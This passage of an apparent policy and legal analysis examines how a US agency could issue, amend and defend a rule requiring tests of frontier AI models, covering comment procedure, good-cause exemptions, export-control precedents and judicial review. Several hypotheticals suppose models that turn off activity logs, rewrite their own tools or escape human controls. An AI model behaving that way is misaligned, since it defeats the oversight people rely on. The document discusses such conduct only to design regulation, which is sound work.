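People can't comment usefully on a test if they don't know why the agency chose it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must disclose the technical data behind a proposal in time for the public to comment on it. The same court applied this rule in 2008, after the Federal Communications Commission released redacted studies of radio interference. It ordered the commission to disclose the redacted parts of the studies it had relied on. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that section 553 contains no such duty. The Supreme Court may eventually agree with him, but an agency writing a rule today would be reckless to rely on that.

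The precursor rule would rest on sensitive data. CAISI might justify its limit of five failures in 100 tasks with detailed records of how a dozen models behaved. Publishing all the records would help developers train models to pass the test and might show an attacker how to disable a log. Some records would contain trade secrets. If the evidence included results from the National Security Agency's classified benchmark, most commenters couldn't legally see those results.

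The department could publish its method, the 20 sample tasks and each model's score without naming the developers. It could let outside experts and opposing lawyers examine the rest under a confidentiality order, as the Federal Communications Commission does with some business data. If unclassified tests can support the same conclusion, it should avoid relying on classified results. A company could still argue that it needed the withheld records to criticize the rule, but the legal risk would be much smaller than if the department had kept the whole test secret.

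### When the technology changes before the rule is final

An agency can change its proposal in response to comments, but the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could reasonably have foreseen the change. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed to narrow an exemption from wage law and then decided not to. The Supreme Court allowed this because anyone reading a proposal should realize that the agency might not adopt it. Agencies have less freedom to add something new than to drop what they proposed.

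Halfway through the comment period, a developer might release a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that, given enough time to work on each problem, rewrites its own tools and turns off its activity log. The proposed threshold of 10^25 wouldn't cover it. The department could probably lower the threshold to 4 × 10^24 if it had asked whether 10^25 was the right figure. It could count the computation used to answer questions only if it had raised that possibility in the notice. To replace the compute threshold with one based on research spending, it would almost certainly need a new notice, because the rule might then cover companies that had ignored the proposal.

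A second notice would add about five months, assuming another three-month OIRA review and a two-month comment period. By then another model might have changed the facts again. The best way to avoid a second notice is to publish several specific alternatives in the original one and ask for evidence on each. A general warning that anything might change isn't enough, because courts expect the notice to give people a fair idea of the options.

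### Facts that only the companies have

Some of the most useful evidence would come from the companies that the rule restricts. For example, the department can't tell whether its limit of five failures in 100 tasks is sensible without knowing how often harmless models disable a control by accident, and the developers have most of the test results. If a harmless model does this in 3 percent of tasks, perhaps by deleting a log while freeing up disk space, and the tasks are independent, it has about an 18 percent chance of failing at least five, which would trigger access restrictions. If the accident rate is 1 percent, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

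Companies also have a reason to choose which results to share. A company that wants a looser rule can submit the tests with many accidental failures and leave out the rest, so the overall picture could be misleading even if each number is true. In 2006 Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to change their proposals in the direction business commenters wanted, while other commenters had much less influence. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, also complains of corporations' outsized role. Business comments may persuade officials partly because they contain better information, but that is not very reassuring if nobody else can check it.

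Officials could ask every developer for the same complete set of results, including failed and abandoned tests, and have a named executive sign the answer, since lying to a federal agency is a crime. CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests itself. Rivals would also help, because a company with a safer model has an incentive to point out another company's unusually high accident rate. None of this would reveal a problem that all the developers had missed or preferred not to discuss, so the department should also seek out academic researchers and former employees.

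### Mass comments and AI-written comments

Agencies received fake comments before chatbots existed. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted more than 7 million of them under invented names, using simple software.

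Language models make fake comments harder to spot because each comment can be different. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the website received on the proposal, and people whom Weiss asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and asked it to remove the fake comments.

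Southern California's air pollution authority recently rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposed it, according to Skerry, who cites the *Los Angeles Times*. The comments may not have decided the vote, and the authority's board has many elected local officials, who may pay more attention to the number of comments than a federal department should. But federal agencies are also poorly prepared for such comments. GAO's later overview, also titled *Federal Rulemaking*, notes that agencies don't always check whether comments are authentic.

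For the precursor rule, 20,000 short comments would be a manageable nuisance. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work. Five hundred long technical submissions could take longer. If each took an engineer half a day, they would take 2,000 hours, and a model can produce such submissions cheaply, with invented references. The department would still have to find the few that raised a serious point, because a criticism can be valid even if a machine wrote it.

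AI could also improve the comments. A small university group could use a model to check the false-alarm calculation or search the draft for loopholes, work that once required a large law firm. The department could encourage this by asking commenters to include their data and code, so that staff could check a claim regardless of who wrote it.

### What comments are worth

The Department of Justice (1947) wrote in its manual on the newly passed Act that the procedure was meant to guarantee the public a chance to participate. That matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies already have easy access to senior officials. With a public docket, a researcher or a rival can see what a company submitted and contradict it. Under the June 2026 order's voluntary framework, by contrast, the government uses a classified benchmark and outsiders have nothing to examine.

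Participation also makes the rule better. In the sample clause, outsiders could find the loophole for repeated training and supply the accident rates that show whether the limit of five failures is reasonable. An agency that skipped comments would discover these problems only after the rule took effect, when the loophole would leave dangerous models untested and the limit might restrict harmless ones. It would also have a weaker defense in court, since judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it made its decision.

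The comment period takes two of the 30 months. Answering the comments takes longer, but the agency spends much of that time correcting the rule. The two OIRA reviews take six months and the first draft takes nine, so Congress could save far more time by limiting White House review and paying for enough engineers to write a good proposal quickly.

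## Faster ways to issue and amend a rule

Some supporters of AI regulation would let the agency skip most of this procedure. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the licensing of AI models from parts of the APA, from OIRA review and from the Paperwork Reduction Act. They accept that slow procedure may protect the public from hurried rules, but they consider hurried AI development far more dangerous.

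The argument that an agency has to skip or shorten public comment is roughly that AI changes faster than rules do and that a rule fails once it falls behind. The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second holds only for rules like compute thresholds, not for simpler duties such as reporting stolen model weights.

Halving the comment period would save one month in the 30-month schedule, which also weakens the conclusion, since it assumes that comment is what makes rules slow. Paperwork clearance seems to take longer. Mark and Scher put it at up to 208 days, and the steps they list add up to 268 days including the White House's final 60-day review. But an agency can run most of that process alongside a new rulemaking. Clearance becomes a bigger obstacle later, when officials want to change a few questions on a form and need approval again. Congress can remove that obstacle without changing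 public comment.

The ordinary procedure is too slow for a sudden danger and too cumbersome for frequent small revisions to an otherwise sound rule. The law already provides some alternatives.

### When an agency may skip comment

Under the APA's good cause exemption, an agency can skip notice and comment if it finds the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes its reasons with the rule. According to GAO, agencies use "unnecessary" for technical corrections, "impracticable" for tight deadlines and "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) points out that courts have called the exemption "essentially an emergency procedure". But Schneider (2021) found that judges disagree about what qualifies and how far to trust the agency's judgment.

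In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials had good cause to skip public comment on rules that let them revoke the licenses of pilots they considered a security threat. The court agreed that delay could leave dangerous people licensed to fly, even though the officials had acted 16 months after the September 11 attacks. The Supreme Court accepted a similarly specific reason in *Biden v. Missouri*, where the health department skipped comment on its vaccination rule because acting before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths.

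The Washington court rejected a much weaker claim of emergency in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). EPA had rushed through a rule that let one manufacturer, Navistar, pay penalties and keep selling truck engines that missed a pollution limit. Its competitors sued, and the court found no emergency beyond Navistar's own financial trouble.

An AI agency could claim good cause to skip public comment if a model already in use had begun disabling its safety controls and each week of delay exposed more customers. The agency couldn't rely on the general speed of AI progress, which has been widely known for years. If that counted as an emergency, the agency could skip comment on every rule.

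An agency that claims good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. GAO counted 116 major interim final rules issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them and asked for comments on nearly all. Outside the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, they issued only two to ten major rules a year without a proposal.

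Late comments are better than none, but by the time they arrive, companies have spent money on complying and officials have committed themselves to the rule. Agencies also have little reason to issue a final version. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study that found no final version for about 60 percent of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s. The Commerce Department moved its target date for finalizing one April 2024 export rule from August 2024 to September 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

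The leading case is *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), in which the Supreme Court upheld two final rules that had begun as interim ones. The Court reasoned that the interim versions contained everything a proposal must contain, so the public had received proper notice. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a draft report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reads the opinion as suggesting that an agency need not even show good cause, which would be a very large loophole. But the Court was judging the final rules, which the agencies had issued after reading comments. A developer that faced a penalty while an interim rule was in force could still argue that the agency had needed good cause to issue it.

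The APA also exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the appeals court in New York applied this exemption to a post-September 11 program that required men from certain countries to register with the government. The court reasoned that public debate about why officials distrusted a particular country could have revealed intelligence and damaged relations with that country.

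Mark and Scher think AI licensing could also qualify for the foreign affairs exemption, but a recent ruling suggests otherwise. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed immigration appeals without taking comments first. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a federal court in Washington set aside most of the challenged changes, partly because the government's reading of the exemption would have covered almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed. An AI agency might use the exemption for a rule on sharing model weights with allied governments. It would have much more trouble using it for a rule that licenses a Texas company's training runs, even if officials wrote the rule with China in mind.

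### Export control, which is already exempt

BIS, the export control agency, already has much of the freedom that Mark and Scher want for an AI regulator. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's work from the APA's sections on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. But BIS still has to publish its rules, the President has to notify two congressional committees before the rules change, and a company facing a civil penalty still gets a formal hearing. Companies can bring constitutional claims, but they can't use the APA to overturn an export control on the grounds that BIS explained it badly.

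BIS used this freedom in January 2025 for its rule on chips and model weights. BIS (2025) made the rule effective on January 13, a week before President Trump took office, and received 67 comments on it afterward. Companies had 120 days to start complying with most of it, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. By mid-May, when that period ended, the new administration had shelved the rule and promised to repeal it formally and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

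Both took another 18 months. In the meantime the rule stayed in the regulations, and exporters had to guess which parts of it still mattered. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the rule had moved a license requirement from November 2023 to a different section of the regulations. That requirement covers advanced chips sold to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. Exporters asked whether it had lapsed along with the new rule, and they were in doubt for a year until BIS told them on May 31, 2026 that it had not, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

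The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that sells a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licenses for chip exports to five more countries, with an exception for American companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, and people have 60 days from then to comment.

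"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that peaks at 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the limit. At the working speed assumed earlier, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS may have good reasons for setting the limit this low, since customers also rent chips to run models that are already trained. But companies can argue about the number only after it binds them. They may not know whom to persuade, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

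This history weakens the argument that procedural exemptions make rulemaking faster. BIS didn't have to take comments, yet it needed 18 months to replace a rule it had disowned, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reflects how long the industry had been waiting. The delay most likely occurred because officials couldn't agree on what they wanted. An exemption from procedure helps an agency act quickly only after it has decided what to do.

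Exemption from notice and comment also makes a rule easier to remove. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency normally has to go through notice and comment to repeal a rule. BIS doesn't. In September 2025 it extended its export restrictions to the affiliates of companies it had already listed, and in November it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months to the suspension on the day it was due to end. If an AI regulator had the same freedom, a later administration would probably use it to lift developers' duties just as fast.

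### Guidance, outside standards and license conditions

An agency can sometimes avoid amending a rule, and the quickest way is to issue guidance. Guidance is lawful when it explains a duty that already exists. BIS's notice of May 2026 is an example. An AI agency could likewise use guidance to explain how to count operations when a training run crashes and restarts.

An agency could not use guidance to set the threshold. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required enclosures for dangerous animals to be strong enough to contain them, and an internal memo added that the surrounding fence had to be eight feet high. Inspectors cited an Indiana big-cat dealer for having a six-foot fence. The appeals court in Chicago sided with the dealer. Nobody can derive an eight-foot minimum from a duty to build a strong enclosure, so the department was making a new rule and should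 have asked for comments. The same reasoning would apply if an agency's regulation required "safe training" and a memo set the threshold at 10^26.

A court can still set aside cautiously worded guidance if officials treat it as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the appeals court in Washington set aside an EPA document on how factories should monitor their emissions. The document had a standard disclaimer that it was not binding, but EPA expected state officials to follow it when they issued permits.

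The agency could also adopt a technical standard written by engineers outside the government. This saves drafting time, but the Federal Register's regulations let an agency adopt only a particular edition. If the standards body later publishes a better test, the old one stays in force until the agency amends its rule, which may not happen for decades. For example, Congress let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopt existing standards without public comment during its first two years, and in 1971 the agency quickly set exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals this way. Most of those limits are still in force, although the agency itself considers many of them outdated.

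The sample precursor clause avoids this problem by fixing the method and the pass mark in the rule and letting CAISI replace the secret tasks. That should be lawful as long as the new tasks measure the same thing at about the same difficulty. If CAISI made them so much harder that most models failed, it would in effect have changed the pass mark, and developers could fairly demand a new rulemaking.

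Conditions in a single license can change fastest. If a new kind of model needs stronger security, the agency can require it in the next license and explain why. But it can't use one company's case just to announce a rule for everyone else. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), the Supreme Court considered an earlier labor board decision that ordered employers to give unions lists of workers in future elections but excused the employers in that case. Most of the justices thought the board should have used rulemaking. The Court still enforced a later order against Wyman-Gordon, so the limit is fairly weak.

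A condition that applies to every applicant belongs in a rule. In January 2026, BIS put such conditions in a rule for some chip exports to China, including a requirement that an independent laboratory in the United States check each product's performance (Federal Register, 2026).

Export law goes further than license conditions because it lets BIS send one company a letter requiring a license for something other companies may do freely. The Institute for Law & AI describes this power, and it has a basis in the U.S. Code. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to named AI models. An ordinary AI agency would need Congress to grant it a similar power expressly.

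### Broad principles or detailed rules

The agency might rarely need to amend a rule that was broad enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this approach for frontier AI. Regulators would begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and closely supervise how each developer met them. They would quickly build expertise and write more detailed rules as they learned. Some duties could be detailed from the start.

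A rule could state a principle, such as "A developer shall prevent its models from disabling human controls." This would cover a dangerous model however little computation went into it, so a developer couldn't escape the rule by training just below a threshold. It would also discourage a developer from doing the minimum on a checklist and ignoring dangers the list left out. But the developer couldn't be sure in advance how much testing was enough, and the agency would have to argue about that in every case.

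Fair notice limits what the agency can do with such a principle. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters for brief nudity and swearing because the commission had begun treating such moments as indecent only after the programs aired. An AI agency would face the same problem if it fined a developer for skipping a test that nobody had thought necessary at the time. The fine would be more likely to hold up in court if the agency first ordered the developer to run the test and fined it only for refusing.

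The "general duty" clause in workplace safety law is a useful model. It requires employers to remove recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. To enforce it, the government generally has to show that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it. For AI, the best evidence would often be developers' published safety frameworks. A company that had named a danger in its framework could hardly claim it had no warning. But companies might respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

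Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that a regulator who rejects those assumptions might prefer more detailed rules. They assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is plausible, and that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing rules, which is more doubtful. Principles are faster to draft partly because they leave the hard decisions to inspectors. An official who can't specify in a rule how much testing is enough may not be able to tell whether a particular company has done enough either, and will face that company's experts alone.

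The agency should write detailed rules for registration, record-keeping and incident reports, where developers need certainty, and use principles for safety measures that are still changing. It can turn a principle into a detailed rule once most developers have settled on a method. Given *Hoctor*, it should use notice and comment to do so.

### Clauses for changing a definition

Even a good definition will need changing, and Congress can set the procedure for changing it in advance. Suppose the precursor rule is in force, and on March 1, 2030 CAISI finds a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the rule's threshold of 10^25. The department wants to lower the threshold to 3 × 10^24. If it had a draft ready that day, the remaining steps in the earlier schedule would still take 18 months.

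| Clause in the statute | Earliest new threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may move the threshold by ordinary rule | September 2031 | Too slow for an emergency |
| Congress must approve a new definition | After September 2031 | Congress may never vote |
| The agency reviews the definition every January | July 2032, if officials wait for the review | A review changes nothing by itself |
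| The definition expires at the end of 2034 | No help before then | Coverage may lapse by accident |
| The agency may issue a temporary order on 30 days' notice | March 31, 2030 | Officials may overuse it |

The simplest clause would let the agency both raise and lower the threshold. FRONTIER allows only increases, so the department could not lower the threshold in response to evidence of danger. With a clause that allowed both and real evidence of danger, the department could claim good cause and issue an interim final rule within weeks, but it would have to defend that claim in court.

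The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is far more cautious. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule, but under the Senate text it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. This gives elected politicians control over the program's reach, but Congress can already change a statute by passing another one. In a crisis, the clause would add an agency rulemaking to the work of passing a law, and the bill sets no deadline for a vote and no limit on debate. Congress could improve the clause by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 30 days.

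Periodic review works better for gradual change than for sudden change. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires the Secretary to update a plan for permanent oversight at least once a year, but the update is only advice to Congress. Agencies can miss even binding deadlines. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, but the agency left its 1978 lead standard unchanged until 2008.

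An expiry date forces a decision, though often at the last minute. One of BIS's chip definitions contained a date of April 13, 2026, and BIS (2026) published an extension only four days earlier. Drafters also have to decide what expires. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill sets no end date for its ban on releasing advanced systems without taking part in the program. It would be safer to let the old definition continue until a new one replaces it, and to reserve expiry dates for emergency measures.

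Drug law has a tested version of the temporary order. Since 1984 the attorney general, acting through the Drug Enforcement Administration, has been able to place a new drug in the most tightly controlled category when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Before issuing the order, the agency must publish a notice, wait at least 30 days, consult the health department, and consider how people are abusing the drug and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, plus one more if a permanent rule is in progress.

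The waiting period can give the public time to stop a temporary ban. In August 2016 the agency announced plans to temporarily ban two chemicals in kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. Users and members of Congress protested, and in October the agency withdrew the plan and asked for public comments. The time limit on temporary orders has been less reliable. In February 2018 the agency issued a temporary order against a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making the controls permanent in July 2025.

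In the 2030 example, a similar power would bring the smaller model under the testing duty by the end of March. The order would last until March 2032, which is six months longer than the department needs to issue a permanent rule. Thirty days would be too long to wait if the model were already escaping its controls, so the agency would also need the power to order its developer to stop.

Congress should not copy the drug statute's limits on court review. That statute bars direct challenges to a temporary order, although the Supreme Court confirmed in *Touby* that a defendant can contest the order in a criminal trial. An AI developer that thinks the Secretary has misread the evidence shouldn't have to break the law to get a judge to review the order.

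## What courts would demand of the rule

A developer that objects to the precursor rule will probably sue as soon as the department publishes it. The judge must first decide whether the department had legal authority to issue the rule, and since *Loper Bright* must interpret the statute independently. Bolinder (2026) warns that courts can't skip this step and go straight to the agency's reasons. If the department had that authority and followed the procedure, the judge applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, asking whether the rule is reasonable and reasonably explained.

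### The seatbelt case

The modern version of this review comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. Federal regulators had required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash, with either airbags or self-fastening seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach. In 1981 the regulators decided that too many people would detach them, and repealed the whole requirement. The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal and won.

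The Supreme Court has held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be attributed to the agency's expertise.

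If detachable belts didn't work, the regulators could have required airbags, which they considered effective. Their clearest mistake was never discussing this alternative. In court, the industry's lawyers offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The justices refused to consider these reasons because a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave. An agency doesn't have to examine every conceivable option, but the regulators had to consider airbags because the existing standard already allowed them.

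The regulators had also said they couldn't predict whether automatic belts would increase seatbelt use. Surveys showed use more than doubling, but the cars surveyed had devices that discouraged driving unbelted, and their buyers weren't typical. The Court let the agency discount the surveys but faulted it for overlooking inertia, since an automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Officials may act on incomplete data, but they have to explain what the evidence does show and can't just cite "substantial uncertainty."

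The Transportation Department then adopted a new requirement for automatic protection, whose phase-in began in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. Courts apply the same test to issuing and repealing a rule, so the test would also give an AI rule some protection from a later administration that opposed it.

That protection may weaken. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, points out that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires much less than *State Farm* does. In 1935 the Court upheld a regulation just because a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. Pierce thinks the present majority could return to a similar test, although in 2025 the justices unanimously applied the duty to explain a change of position. A weaker test would make a compute threshold easier to issue and easier to repeal. Pierce worries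 more about the second effect, with national policy reversing every four to eight years.

### Answering the comments

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Ohio v. EPA* shows how much can depend on one comment. EPA had found that 23 states lacked adequate plans to stop ozone pollution from drifting into neighboring states, so it wrote a single plan for all of them. The plan required pollution controls up to the point where extra spending brought little improvement. Commenters warned that EPA would have to redo its analysis if some states dropped out. EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states.

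Other courts then temporarily removed 12 states from the plan, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions EPA had planned to address. Five justices suspended the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it. EPA's clause showed that it knew about the problem, but Justice Gorsuch wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA published a fuller answer after the oral argument, too late for the Court to consider. The case arose under the Clean Air Act, which has its own version of the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

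Justice Barrett, dissenting with three others, thought the commenters had barely raised the point. She also thought the number of states probably made no difference, because EPA had based its limits on national industry data. If she was right about that, EPA lost for not answering a mistaken objection. An AI agency should therefore answer even a weak technical objection if it goes to the core of the analysis.

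### Predicting harm that nobody has seen

An agency regulating precursors of superintelligence would have to rely on predictions about events that have never happened. The Supreme Court reviewed a comparable prediction about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that waste buried in salt would never leak. The Commission admitted that water might get in after a shift in the rock, a meteor strike or human intrusion, but considered this unlikely.

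The Court upheld the assumption 8–0. Justice O'Connor noted that the commission used it only for a limited purpose and had offset its optimism by assuming that all the radioactive gases would escape before anyone sealed the site. The commission was also making predictions in its own field, "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer most.

The Court repeated this advice in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The regulators' environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for not fully analyzing the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should accept regulators' choices about what to analyze if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

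The government would cite both cases in defense of an AI rule, but they would help less than it might hope. Both concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental harm but doesn't tell them what to decide. A rule that makes companies spend money or hold back a product imposes much more than a duty to study harm. Kavanaugh noted that a company denied approval for a project can still argue that the agency gave environmental harm too much weight. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that ordinary review should still apply where a flawed report leaves the agency's decision without a reasonable explanation.

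A new AI agency could satisfy some of O'Connor's conditions. A compute threshold has a limited purpose if it only decides who must run a test, but not if it is the basis for a ban. The department could interpret each failed task pessimistically and offset this by letting a model fail four tasks in 100. But it would have nothing like the commission's long experience with reactors. A judge would probably defer to its interpretation of CAISI's test results and be much more skeptical of an unsupported forecast of disaster.

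The department wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, though. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, four justices said that regulators had to find a significant risk before they tightened an exposure limit. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. They also let regulators make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if other scientists disagreed. The decision interpreted a workplace safety law, but it is a sensible model for AI, where experts disagree widely.

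Courts' deference to an agency's predictions doesn't extend to questions of law, though predictions and legal questions are easy to confuse. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a ruling that had upheld Biden-era rules for gas appliances, as Birle (2026) reports in *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*. The order only sent the case back for reconsideration, but Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *SCOTUS’s GVR in American Gas* (2026) identifies a larger question in the case, whether an agency can win deference by presenting its reading of a statute as a finding of fact. In a frontier AI case, whether a model deleted its activity log would be a question of fact, but whether the deletion counts as escaping "human control" would be a question of law unless Congress had let the department define the phrase.

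### A suit over the 10^25 threshold

Suppose the statute requires the Secretary to set the testing threshold at the level that best identifies models capable of contributing to mass casualties. The Secretary chooses 10^25 operations. A developer planning a model with 4 × 10^25 operations sues, and its lawyers make their three best arguments.

**The threshold doesn't match the danger.** Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and hasn't caused mass casualties, while a distilled model could be dangerous and fall well below it. The department would reply that crossing the threshold only triggers a test, that any workable threshold will misclassify some models, and that an agency may deal with a large problem in stages. To support this reply, it needs CAISI's results to show that the dangerous ability is much more common in models above the threshold than in those below it, rather than a single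 frightening example.

**The department ignored 10^26.** This is the equivalent of the airbags in *State Farm*. Three states use 10^26, and so did the Commerce Department in its 2024 reporting proposal and its 2025 export rule. The department should acknowledge the difference and explain it, with a comparison like this one, in which all the figures are illustrative:

| Threshold | Models tested a year | Models with the precursor | Cost at $2 million a test |
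|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12 | 3 | $24 million |
| 10^25 | 50 | 5 | $100 million |
| 10^24 | 200 | 6 | $400 million |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in two more dangerous models for an extra $76 million, or $38 million each. Lowering it again brings in only one more, for $300 million. The department could reasonably stop at 10^25, much as EPA stopped where extra spending on pollution controls achieved little. The figures for the bottom row would be hard to get, because CAISI would have to test a good sample of smaller models before any rule made developers submit them.

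The department didn't answer a trade association's comment that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold that covers 15 developers today might cover 150 in a few years, including universities. It replied only that it would review the threshold every January. That is very close to EPA's mistake, since a promise to review a problem doesn't explain why the rule makes sense despite it. A good answer would have included a forecast of how many developers the rule would cover, an estimate of what testing would cost the smaller ones, and either a reason to include them or an exemption. If the record lacks these, the government's lawyers can't supply them in court.

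The unanswered comment is the easiest problem to avoid, but it is probably the greatest threat to the rule, because the developer could win on it even if 10^25 is a sensible number.

The developer might also claim that the rule restricts free speech. In a 1990s challenge to export licensing, a federal district court treated the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program, as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that a system of approvals could survive even if the Amendment applies. A duty to test a product before release looks easier to defend than a duty on researchers to keep their methods secret, which Mark and Scher consider presumptively unconstitutional.

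### Costs and benefits of preventing a catastrophe

An agency's statute determines how far it must weigh costs. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it held that EPA had to consider cost under a provision that let it regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary." If an AI statute is unclear about costs, the department should analyze them, and do so carefully, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency relied on an analysis with a serious error.

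The White House requires such an analysis for the most expensive rules anyway. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, tells agencies to regulate only when the benefits justify the costs, though it recognizes that some benefits are hard to quantify. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, of January 31, 2025, introduced the demand for ten repeals and yearly limits on the total cost of each agency's new rules, after subtracting savings from repeals. It exempts rules that concern a national security function, and that exemption might cover an AI testing rule. Neither order gives companies a right to sue an agency that disobeys it.

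The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, but nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. The 2025 order restored a 2003 White House manual that suggests a break-even calculation for benefits that officials can't quantify. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the precursor rule costs $1 billion a year, mostly because of delayed releases, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion:

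$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1/10,000

The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 10,000. If the chance without the rule is 1 in 1,000, the rule has to cut it by a tenth. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the rule would cost more than it saves even if it removed the danger completely.

The result also depends on the size of the loss. If a life is valued at about $13 million, roughly the figure federal agencies have used in recent years, a $10 trillion loss is equivalent to some 770,000 deaths. FRONTIER's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at just over $1 billion in property damage. If the rule prevented only incidents of that size, it would have to prevent about one a year to be justified.

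Critics object that such probabilities are invented. An official who wants the rule can choose 1 in 1,000, an opponent can choose 1 in 100,000, and nobody can prove either wrong. The usual reply is that a department that refuses to estimate the probability still assumes one. If it rejects the rule on cost grounds, it has acted as if the rule would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 10,000.

The reply is correct that officials can't avoid a judgment, but it doesn't show that their judgment is any good. A break-even calculation can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the same rule would need to reduce the risk by only one in a million. The department therefore needs evidence that the danger is real and that testing reduces it, such as reports of escapes, data on how often models disable their controls, and estimates from experts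 on both sides of the debate.

The agency could organize this evidence as the nuclear commission's staff did in *Baltimore Gas*. They identified events that could breach a waste site, estimated how likely each was and modeled how contaminated water would spread. In an AI forecast, the agency could estimate the chances that a model escapes, that nobody stops it in time, and that it then causes great harm. Some of these estimates would be guesses, but a judge could see which ones were based on test data.

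Break-even analysis has a precedent in airport security, where officials can't calculate the chance of an attack. The Transportation Security Administration used it for its 2016 rule on body scanners, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule the following year.

### Who can sue, and when

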